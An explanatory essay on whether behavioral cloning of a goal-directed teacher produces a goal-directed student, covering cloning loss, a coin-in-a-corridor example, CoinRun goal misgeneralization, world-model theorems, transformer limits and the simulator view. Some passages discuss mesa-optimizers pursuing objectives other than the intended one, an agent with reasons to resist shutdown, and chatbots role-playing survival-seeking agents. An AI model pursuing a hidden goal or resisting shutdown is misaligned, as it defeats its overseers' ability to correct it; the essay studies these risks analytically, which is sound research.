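# Whether behavioral cloning of a goal-directed teacher produces a goal-directed student

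## What it would mean for the student to have a goal

Behavioral cloning trains a machine-learning model by example. Developers record what an agent, called the teacher, does in many situations, then train a model, called the student, to predict the teacher's action in each. The method goes back to the late 1980s. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists ALVINN, a self-driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands, among the method's early uses. Researchers have since applied it to robots and game-playing programs. The basic training of a language model, which learns to predict the next word in human writing, has much the same form.

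Many teachers pursue goals. For example, a driver tries to get home, and a chess program searches for a winning move. The student learns only from the resulting choices, and it might acquire the teacher's goal, a different goal, or no goal at all. The difference matters to people who work on AI safety because a system that pursues a goal may act in new situations in ways that nobody saw during training.

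In January 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published an essay, "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", which offered imitation as a way to build an agent that is not goal-directed. Wei Dai questioned this in a reply. Dai could not see how a student could predict what a goal-directed teacher would do in situations outside the training data without performing the same sort of computation as the teacher. If the student could not generalize in this way, Dai thought, it was more like a tool than an agent.

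Shah answered that if an assistant pursues X only because its user does, and switches to Y when the user switches, then it is directed at "whatever goal Rohin has" and not really at X. Such an assistant would also lack some of the subgoals that make goal-directed systems worrying, such as acquiring resources for itself. Another commenter, ESRogs, asked what would cause the switch, since a finished network that had learned from demonstrations of X would presumably keep pursuing X. Shah agreed, and explained that the system he had in mind kept learning from its user, which ordinary behavioral cloning does not do. He expected a present-day imitator to "extrapolate somehow" when it met a kind of resource absent from its training, perhaps by acquiring the resource, leaving it alone or burning it.

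By then the two positions were closer than they had first seemed. Dai was arguing about a student that generalizes as its teacher would, and Shah doubted that current imitators generalize that way.

### What the cloning loss measures

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. Write π for the student's policy, s for a situation and a for an action. The cloning loss is

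L(π) = E[ −log π(a | s) ],

where the average runs over the situations that the teacher meets and the actions that the teacher takes in them. For each recorded choice, training looks up the probability that the student gave to the teacher's action and charges the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.9 costs about 0.11, 0.5 costs about 0.69, and the charge grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In practice the expectation becomes a plain average over N recorded pairs, which is how *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it. If the teacher varies its choice within a single situation, no student can reach zero, and the best available policy matches the teacher's frequencies. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, a perfect student scores exactly zero.

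Nothing in this formula refers to what happened after the action. One might suspect that outcomes get in anyway, since a recorded trajectory shows where each action led. A short derivation in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) rules this out. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each change of situation. Taking logarithms gives

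log P(trajectory) = Σ log π(a | s) + constant,

and the constant holds all the environment's terms. The student's policy cannot affect them, so they drop out of training. A move that decides the game therefore counts for no more than a move that changes nothing.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study a student that learns from trajectories containing no rewards, recorded from a teacher whose policy can be good or bad. The student may still collect plenty of reward. They restate a standard result that the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most the order of R × H × ε, where R is the largest possible total reward, H is the number of steps, and ε is how often the student's action differs from the teacher's in situations the teacher encounters. When ε is zero, the student does exactly as well as the teacher. This result applies only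 to the environment in which the trajectories were recorded.

In use, the student may meet situations that differ from those in the recordings, which is called distribution shift. The student can cause this itself when a small early mistake leads somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no example to follow and makes another mistake. If every step can earn up to one unit of reward, then R equals H and the bound above grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that the logarithmic loss reduces this to linear growth when the teacher is deterministic and one policy is used for every step. Distribution shift can also come from changes in the world, such as someone moving the furniture. Neither bound covers this second kind of shift, which matters most for whether the student has a goal.

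Comparing cloning with two related methods shows what it leaves out. Distillation trains a student on another model's outputs, sometimes including its full probabilities. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, a cloned driver learns only that the teacher turned right at a crossroads, while a distilled driver learns that the teacher gave turning right a probability of 80% and turning left 20%. These probabilities convey something about how the teacher weighed its options, but only at the crossroads in the data. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further by inferring a reward function that would explain the teacher's behavior. The designers then deliberately give a system that goal by training it to maximize the reward. Cloning has no such step, so any goal the student acquires is a by-product of learning to match the teacher's actions.

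### Three questions in one

"Does the student have a goal?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Saying that the student has a goal can mean that it behaves as if it had one. This test is weak because any behavior maximizes some score, such as one that awards a point for each action the system actually takes. Even if we only consider sensible goals, a perfect clone of a goal-directed teacher passes automatically in the situations the teacher faced, because it takes the same actions there.

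Having a goal can also mean that the student computes plans internally, which is a matter of mechanism. An optimizer is a system that searches among options for one that scores well on some objective. The training process is an optimizer, since it searches possible network weights for a low loss, but the network it finds need not be one. Shah's companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One works out the best move from the board and the rules using minimax, an algorithm that assumes best play from both sides. The other looks up its move in a giant table.

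The question can also be whether the student pursues outcomes in new situations. Shah distinguishes the minimax player from the table by reversing the rules, so that three in a row loses. Minimax still plays perfectly, while the table keeps making lines and loses. On Shah's account, saying that a system has a goal means that we can predict its behavior in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed behavior from habits. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes a standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which says that habits are controlled by preceding stimuli and goal-directed behavior by its consequences. From here on, "goal-directed" means that the system chooses an action because of the outcome it leads to, so the choice changes when the route to that outcome changes.

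Internal planning and the pursuit of outcomes often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A simple robot that keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect, without a map or plan. A commenter on that essay still thought the robot was "somewhat" goal-directed. Conversely, Shah mentions an agent that searches through its options for one whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody would say this agent has a goal in the ordinary sense.

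Shah seems to have judged game-playing networks first by their mechanism and later by their conduct. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising lines of play and counts how often it visits each first move. In the 2019 thread, Shah said that the program was goal-directed because of the search, and that the network alone was not, although it would beat the person asking. About a year later, a commenter under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, apparently Shah again, listed the closely related AlphaZero without its search among systems that "still seem fairly goal-directed", and described goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum.

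*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behavior and the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it walks to a goal square in grid mazes that it can see in full. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was not relying on a preferred direction. It also fetched a key whenever a locked door blocked the way. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues then used probes, small models that try to read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several steps long. The probes show that this information is present but not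 that the model uses it to choose its moves, though the moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining internal activity because behavior alone can mislead. A system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with a different goal may behave well while that is useful to it.

### A coin in a corridor

A small example shows how little the cloning loss reveals about whether the student has a goal. A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right, with a coin in cell 10. The teacher starts somewhere to the left of the coin, sees the whole corridor, and can step left or right. It plans by working out the length of the shortest route to the coin after each possible first step, then takes the step with the shorter route. The record contains ten situations, one for each cell from 0 to 9, and the teacher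 steps right in all of them because the coin always lies to the right.

Three different students fit this record. The first is a lookup table that stores "right" for each of the ten situations. The second has a habit of outputting "right" whatever it sees. The third is a planner that seeks the coin, as the teacher does. All three give probability 1 to every recorded action, so their loss is zero, and recording the teacher for another million runs in the same corridor would not distinguish them.

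If we move the coin to cell 0 and start each student in cell 5, the planner goes left and reaches the coin in five steps. The habit walks to the right-hand wall and keeps pushing against it. The table has no entry for a coin in cell 0, so its behavior depends on its default. If the default is a random step, the table will reach the coin after 80 steps on average, but without seeking it.

This test detects a student that acts from habit, but passing it does not show that a student plans. A fourth student might simply step toward the coin, comparing its own position with the coin's and never planning ahead. A fifth might plan as carefully as the teacher but aim for the right-hand end of the corridor, where the coin always was during training. This is the concern about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that are themselves optimizers and may have an objective of their own. Both students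 also reach zero loss. We can tell them apart by putting the coin back in cell 10, blocking the corridor between cells 7 and 8, and opening a tunnel so that a step left from cell 0 leads to cell 10. The only route from cell 5 to the coin then begins with a step left.

| Student | Training corridor | Coin moved to the left end | Way blocked, tunnel open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | right | no entry | no entry |
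| "Go right" habit | right | right | right |
| "Step toward the coin" reflex | right | left | right |
| Planner seeking the coin | right | left | left |
| Planner seeking the right-hand end | right | right | left |

Neither test would be enough alone. The coin-seeking reflex passes the test in which the coin moves, and the planner with the wrong goal behaves just like the habit until something blocks its way. The tunnel test also assumes that the planners understand barriers and tunnels, which they could not have learned in the training corridor. A student that sought the coin but had never met a barrier might fail, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had no goal.

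The video game CoinRun is close to the corridor example. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin, which in the standard version lies at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of agreement with a teacher. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. So a system can fail to pursue the coin even when its training signal depends on the coin, and cloning offers no such signal. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how badly a success rate can mislead here. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but it also ran straight past coins, and a blind baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50%.

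More varied training helps. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent then went after coins anywhere. The variation ruled out the policy of running to the far wall, which no longer always found the coin. But a policy of seeking coins only in the last fifth of the level and running right everywhere else fits the training levels just as well, so something other than the data led the agent to seek coins everywhere.

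The same holds for any finite record of a teacher. Recording more situations rules out more candidates, but there is always another possible student that matches every recorded action and acts differently in the next situation. Assuming that the system is a sensible agent does not remove the problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behavior, and still derive limits on what an observer can predict from behavioral data alone about how the agent will act in a new environment.

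Which candidate the student learns depends on the learning process. The network's design, its starting weights, and the algorithm that adjusts them make some solutions easier to find than others. In the corridor, a learner biased toward short rules would probably settle on "go right", since the answer never changes and planning would be needlessly complex. If the same learner were trained on thousands of different mazes, it might learn to plan instead, because the table needs a new entry for every situation while one planning procedure covers them all. Most of the dispute about cloned planners is about which solutions the learning process favors. Some expect it to favor planning once the teacher's choices are varied enough. Others expect it to produce a simulator, which predicts a planner as it would predict any other process, or causal confusion, in which the student relies on something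 that merely accompanies the teacher's choices, as the right-hand wall accompanied the coin.

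## The view that predicting a planner requires planning

Dai's doubt that a student could predict a planner in new situations without planning itself was the seed of a general argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A planning teacher chooses by working out the consequences of its options, so its choices depend on that calculation.
2. A student cannot memorize all the teacher's choices, because it will meet too many new situations.
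3. The shortest rule that gives the teacher's choices in new situations is the planning calculation itself.
4. Training favors short rules.
5. A student that predicts the teacher well in new situations has therefore probably learned to plan.

Chess shows why this view is appealing. Suppose the teacher would sacrifice its queen to force checkmate three moves later. Adding an enemy pawn that guards one distant square may prevent the mate, in which case the teacher will play something else. The two positions look almost identical, so a student that judges positions by their overall similarity will probably predict the same move in both. To predict both moves correctly, it has to account for the pawn's effect three moves later.

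The first premise is true of a planning teacher by definition, and the second is hard to dispute for a game as large as chess. The fourth is an assumption about learning, and it does not always favor planning, since the shortest rule in the corridor was "go right". The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which fails if some other short rule predicts the teacher nearly as well. Another problem with the third premise is that a short planning program can be very slow to run. A program that plays perfect chess by minimax needs only a few pages of code, but no computer could finish running it from the opening position. A neural network can store millions or billions of numbers but has very little time to calculate before each move, so it may be unable to use the shortest rule.

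### What ruling out memorization proves

The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* quantifies the second premise by calculating how fast a table has to grow. Even with the best compression, a table that covers N inputs needs at least N × log₂(2N) bits for the inputs alone. A network with 100 million 16-bit weights holds 1.6 billion bits. If it picks the teacher's move in 100 million different positions, a table doing the same would need at least 2.8 billion bits, so the network cannot be a table.

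But a program can be something between a lookup table and a planner. In the comments, the essay's author discusses a program that squares the last digit of a number by calculating the digit, then looking up its square in a ten-row table. This works for every whole number, although part of it is pure lookup. Another commenter thought that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup, and a cloned chess player could easily do the same.

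*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves that a policy run on a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, cannot be a table if its success keeps growing with the environment faster than any single repeated action could achieve. In a large enough environment, a table runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. The policy's automaton must contain at least two separate loops, which let it treat endlessly many different inputs alike. The author admits that this is "a long way" from the structure of an agent.

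The planning view needs a much stronger theorem, and John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, has been looking for one. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a theorem, still unproved, that would show that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair sketches an approach that starts with all possible policies, discards those that perform badly across a wide range of environments, and then discards those with very long descriptions, which removes lookup tables. Altair hopes that as the standard of performance rises, the remaining policies look more and more like an agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. But Altair calls the idea "still not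 a conjecture", because most of its terms are not yet defined, and would find a disproof just as exciting. The whole argument therefore depends on a step from "short and competent" to "planner" that is currently an informed hunch.

### Is predicting an agent harder than being one?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made the related argument that predicting what an agent will write can be harder than being that agent. He was responding to a common assumption about language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, that a model trained on human writing could never become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it.

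Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer could choose the two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that processes text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which becomes far harder as the numbers grow. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting those mistakes requires knowing a good deal about how they think. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that GPT-4 has to predict within perhaps 200 serial steps per word. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs have a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

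Most of the extra difficulty disappears in the simplest kind of behavioral cloning. Factoring is hard for the predictor because the writer knew the primes and the predictor is given only their product. A chess student, by contrast, is given the same board position as its teacher. If it ran the teacher's own procedure, it would already have the lowest possible loss, and more intelligence would not reduce that loss. Running the teacher's procedure is therefore sufficient, but the planning view also requires that nothing much simpler would suffice, and Yudkowsky's examples do not support that claim.

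Some of the difficulty can return when the student's data leaves out information that affects the teacher's choices. A student that learns from recorded poker games without seeing the players' cards has to infer what they held, and a student that learns from many unlabeled chess players has to work out whose style it is predicting. The time limit remains even when the student has all this information, since a teacher may search for a minute before each move while the student has a fraction of a second.

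Tom Shlomi made much the same distinction in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that a predictor that learns each step of a process from the steps that caused it will not outperform that process. But text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If records of chess games name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a record that begins with a win for White. Ordinary cloning follows the causal order, with the situation first and the action second.

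Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, agreed that GPTs are predictors but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. For example, a model could forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict a human reasoning through the story step by step. A model forecasting directly might have developed its own methods, but if the step-by-step forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. Christiano thought that copying would be almost useless to a model near the limit of the prediction task. But he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so how much models rely on copying would remain an empirical question.

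Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us much about an imperfect predictor. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the other's move in advance but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a player who ignores the message and guesses will still win a third of the time. Similarly, even if only a planner could predict the teacher perfectly, a student with a good but imperfect score may have found an easier method.

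Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, objected that we can infer little about what a system with limited resources will learn from what the loss would reward in principle. Such a system has to use its computation where it helps most. Kulveit thought that emulating the process behind someone's systematic errors is often the simplest way to predict them, while random errors are not worth the effort. This gives the planning view some support, because a planner's choices are highly systematic. But Kulveit also thought that a model whose limits and architecture differ from a human's could predict human output in a very non-human way.

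Later reviewers still disagreed about *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One accepted that GPTs have a prediction task but saw no argument that the resulting systems are predictors rather than imitators or simulators. Others defended the essay as making only the narrower point that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That point seems right, but it leaves open how a student predicts its teacher.

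### What a competent policy reveals about the world

A theorem from Google DeepMind comes closer to proving part of the third premise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

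They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the full current state and receives a goal, such as "reach cell 3, then cell 8", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

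Richens and colleagues extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery, so that an attempt to step left from cell 5 works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. We set the agent the goal of making 20 attempts, which it wins if it moves left first and at most k attempts work, or if it moves right first and more than k work. When k is 13, the chance that more than 13 work is about 61%, so the best first move is right. When k is 14, the chance that at most 14 work is about 58%, so the best first move is left. We can therefore recover the 70% from the agent's first moves alone, because they switch from right to left at 14 out of 20.

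An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.007 at depth 10,001. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it is competent over long enough sequences. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

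They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that assumes only good average performance and covers agents that act partly at random. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test.

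That limitation matters for cloning because the teacher in the corridor always wanted the coin and always stepped right, so nothing in the record tested whether the student knew what stepping left would do. The theorem also assumes the ability in dispute, since it starts with an agent that already succeeds at a broad range of goals. A low cloning loss on a record of one goal doesn't guarantee that ability. The theorem is more relevant to a student that learned from a teacher with many goals, was told the goal each time, and could then achieve new ones.

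Even then, an agent that has a world model need not plan with it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) considers agents that may be unable to see which state they are in, and shows that they can win the bets as often as possible by moving at random after the first move. Such an agent has to know which side of the bet is more likely, but it does not plan a route. Since the theorem applies to any design, it would also cover an enormous table listing the right first move for every bet.

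A world model does not specify a goal either. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find a goal. Richens and colleagues use a policy and a goal to find the model, so the experimenter has to supply the goal. A model of the slippery corridor would be equally useful for reaching the coin and for avoiding it. Even a student with a complete planner might use it to pursue a goal other than the teacher's, which is the worry about mesa-optimizers.

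### Storing the results of search

The main alternative to the planning view is amortization, which means doing a long calculation in advance and storing the results in a form that takes little computation to reuse. A chess teacher may search before every move. The student has no access to the search, but after millions of examples it can learn which features of a position usually go with which moves. It combines these learned associations when it meets a new position. Human players do something similar when they see a good move at a glance, and Richens and colleagues note that people often handle new tasks with quick heuristics instead of deliberate planning.

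Some arithmetic shows why a network might work this way. If each position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play over the next four plies (a ply is one move by one player). A network with 15 layers that examined one line per layer would examine only 15 of them.

This comparison understates what the network can do, since each layer performs many calculations at once. A four-ply search needs only a modest number of sequential stages: generate the positions, score them, and work back through four rounds of choosing the best move for one side or the other. Space is the bigger problem. If each layer keeps 1,024 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, it holds 65,536 numbers, or about one for every 12 lines.

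But a planner does not have to examine every line. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines that cannot affect the choice, and if it happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine only 1,799 of the 810,000. A strong human player may follow just three or four. The arithmetic makes exhaustive search implausible, but it does not rule out a student that uses stored judgments to pick a few promising moves and looks ahead along those. We can find out whether any trained chess networks do this only by experimenting on them.

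Amortization can also explain some cases that seemed to require planning. In the queen sacrifice example, the student might have learned that this kind of mate fails when a pawn guards the final square. It could then answer correctly in both positions without working through the moves in between, so it would not be planning. It would not be recalling a memorized entry either, because the same rule would apply to many other positions.

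A defender of the planning view can answer that such judgments will sometimes fail, because a long calculation can overturn every usual sign of a good move. The cloning loss is high when a student is confidently wrong. Suppose a student gives the teacher's move a probability of 90% in ordinary positions and 10% in the difficult ones, which make up 5% of the record. The ordinary positions contribute about 0.10 to its average loss and the difficult ones about 0.12. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by improving the student's predictions in the difficult positions, although it might do so by adding more specialized judgments instead of a search.

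The rival accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when the results of past searches no longer apply. If the knight's move in chess changed, a planner that knew the new rule could recalculate, while a student that relied on stored judgments would keep making moves that suited the old rule. But a student that has only seen ordinary chess may have no way to take in the new rule, so its failure to adapt would not prove that it never plans.

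### What one forward pass can compute

There is also a mathematical limit on how much planning a network can do before it answers. A forward pass is a single run of a network from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence.

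In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) assume that the precision of the numbers inside a transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They prove that everything such a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class called uniform TC⁰. This class contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the total with a threshold. "Uniform" means that a single simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for levels of precision far beyond practical use.

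Perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. A computer can solve every problem in uniform TC⁰ in polynomial time, and mathematicians have proved that polynomial time is not enough for the hardest problems in EXPTIME. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play perfectly on boards of every size in a single pass, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal also include a standard formal version of AI planning among the problems that such transformers cannot solve in a single pass. Some of their other examples, such as solving systems of linear equations, depend on the widely held but unproved belief that uniform TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

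These results apply to exact solutions as the input grows without limit, so they do not establish what a large network can do on an ordinary 64-square board. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that transformers may solve small cases of such problems easily. Real teachers also play imperfectly. If a teacher always looks exactly four plies ahead and scores the final positions by adding up the pieces, a circuit of fixed depth could reproduce its choices even on larger boards, though it would have to be extremely wide. The limit is more serious for a teacher that keeps searching until it has an answer, because harder problems then require more sequential steps while the student's number of layers stays the same.

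This weakens the third premise for students that answer in one pass. Even if the teacher's search is the shortest description of its choices, the student may be unable to run it, in which case training can only find an approximation, which might include some shallow planning or none. Yudkowsky took the short time available to GPT-4 as a sign of how demanding its task is, but the limited time is also a reason to expect GPT-4 to use a different method from the writer's.

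The limit does not apply when a model can read its own earlier output, a case that Merrill and Sabharwal exclude from their proof. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass, so a student that learned to write out a teacher's search could carry out a far longer calculation than its layers allow in one pass.

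## The view that the student simulates a planner without being one

A student can work through its teacher's whole plan without having the teacher's goals, just as a novelist can work out how a murderer would hide the body without wishing anyone dead. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, builds a general account of language models on this possibility.

The essay is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. They fit badly into the usual picture of an AI agent with a fixed goal. Depending on the opening it is given, a base model will write a smuggler's plan for crossing a border or a customs officer's plan for catching the smuggler, and it will drop either character if the text moves on to a recipe.

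janus compared the model to the laws of physics. When someone fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are bad at algebra, although those laws governed every movement of the pen. Knowledge and goals belong to the person, who is one of many things that the laws carry forward in time. In the same way, janus called the trained model a simulator, meaning a rule that extends a scene one step at a time, and called the things in the scene simulacra. Some simulacra are agents with goals, while others are storms or timetables. On this view the smuggler wants to cross the border and the model wants nothing.

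An agent that wanted to predict text accurately would have reasons to steer conversations toward predictable subjects and to resist shutdown. janus saw no reason to expect this of a language model, because during training the model only predicts text that already exists. Its predictions never change what it has to predict next, so training never rewards it for influencing anything. The same is true of behavioral cloning from a fixed record.

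The essay's best-known claim is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own abilities. A strong chess predictor could predict the moves of a beginner or of a player who is trying to lose. If the thesis is right, we cannot infer a predictor's goals from the goals of the agents it simulates. But janus assumes that the model has learned to predict and has not picked up some other objective in training, so the thesis cannot show that a trained student has no goals of its own.

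Readers also disagreed about what "simulate" meant. One reviewer took janus to mean that a model predicts text by internally running something like the process that wrote it. The reviewer doubted this, because a model must often solve problems the writer never faced, and thought Yudkowsky's essay on GPTs as predictors had already identified the main problem. Defenders answered that the simulation is the growing text, with each new word as one step, and that janus claimed almost nothing about how the model chooses each word. Their reading is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a student plans.

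The reviewer then asked what the idea ruled out, since AlphaZero also steps through a game move by move. A defender replied that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not continue like him. AlphaZero plays for the best result no matter who made the earlier moves, whereas a predictor uses those moves to infer who is playing.

### Working out which agent to predict

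We can write this use of evidence as a formula. If several agents might have produced a record, then by the ordinary rules of probability

P(action | history) = Σ P(agent | history) × P(action | history, agent),

where the sum runs over the possible agents. The first factor is how likely each agent is, given what has happened so far, and the second is what that agent would do next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same relation for conversation, with the speaker's unstated emotions, beliefs and goals in place of the agent.

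Suppose the corridor has a coin at the right-hand end and an exit at the left. One teacher seeks the coin and the other seeks the exit, and each steps toward its target 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The record does not name the teacher. Before the first step the two are equally likely, so the student should give a step right a probability of 50%. A step right is four times likelier from the coin seeker (80% against 20%), so seeing one makes the odds 4 to 1. After three steps right the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the coin seeker's probability is 64/65, or about 98.5%. The probability of another step right is then

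(64/65 × 0.8) + (1/65 × 0.2) ≈ 0.79,

which is almost the coin seeker's own 80%. Three steps left would have produced the same confidence in the exit seeker. The student's weights are the same in both cases, and only the history decides whose goal its predictions serve.

A student could get these numbers without representing either teacher. If d is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, the odds are 4ᵈ to 1, so a running count of d is enough. The formula describes only what a good predictor outputs, so we need experiments to find out whether a network infers an agent.

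For a small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) generated 10,000 short documents, each from one of three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small recurrent network learned to predict the documents, which never identified their authors. A simple probe could then read the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through a document with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type documents, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas concluded that the network could act like an A-type author when put in the right state, although the network as a whole was not one and had no consistent view of its toy world.

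These authors recited propositions at random, so they had beliefs but no goals. Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment that involves something slightly closer to a goal. A network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the writer meant to praise or criticize. The unit's value predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive, and forcing it up or down changed the tone of what the network wrote. This is good evidence that networks infer hidden facts about a writer and use them, but an intention to praise a product is much less than a plan.

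A predictor that generates its own actions can also act as if it had made a choice that it hasn't made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot doesn't pick an object at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and names an object that fits them when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think that the chatbot likewise keeps a range of possible characters open for itself and narrows the range as it talks.

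The corridor shows how this differs from having a goal. If the student walks by sampling from its own predictions, its first step is equally likely to go either way. A step right then becomes part of the history and makes the coin seeker four times as likely as the exit seeker, so the student tends to keep going right. Over many complete walks, the results look the same as if one of the two teachers had been picked at random for each walk. But if we repeatedly restart the student from the point just after a first step right, it will continue as the exit seeker in about one run in five, whereas a real coin seeker would still seek the coin every time.

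Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, but they do not find this very reassuring. They write that the difference between playing an agent that wants to survive and being one "starts to look a little moot" once a chatbot's actions have real effects, because a chatbot that can send email or move money may do as much damage either way.

### One teacher with one goal

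All these examples involve many possible agents, whereas behavioral cloning in its original form has one teacher, which may have one goal. janus noted this difference, writing that GPT clones the behavior of "a universe" rather than that of a single demonstrator. Near the end of the essay, janus asks, but does not answer, whether a simulator and a reward-seeking agent amount to the same thing when every training example comes from an agent optimized for reward.

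With a single teacher, P(teacher | history) is 1 whatever the history, and the formula shrinks to

P(action | history) = P(action | history, teacher).

The student doesn't have to infer who is acting, and it has no other character to switch to. Suppose it predicts each step by working out the shortest route to the coin and outputting the first step, and we let those outputs move it along the corridor. When we block the way, it turns around and takes the tunnel, so it is goal-directed in the sense used here. Its calculation and behavior are the same even if we describe it as only predicting what a coin seeker would do. Andreas similarly argues, even for models of many writers, that a language model simulating goal-directed behavior has beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's motion-planning software.

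A student that simulates a planner could still differ from one that is a planner in how it handles the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a chess teacher always overlooks a certain kind of knight fork. A student that has the goal of winning and can see the fork will avoid it, which raises its cloning loss, while a student that simulates the teacher will walk into it. So when the teacher's errors are systematic, the loss favors simulating the teacher over adopting its goal and pursuing it better. But a student that has both the goal and the blind spot will also match the teacher's games. It can later behave differently from the simulator if both learn about the fork from some other source, since only the student with the goal of winning has a reason to use what it has learned. A student trained only on the teacher's games will rarely have such a source.

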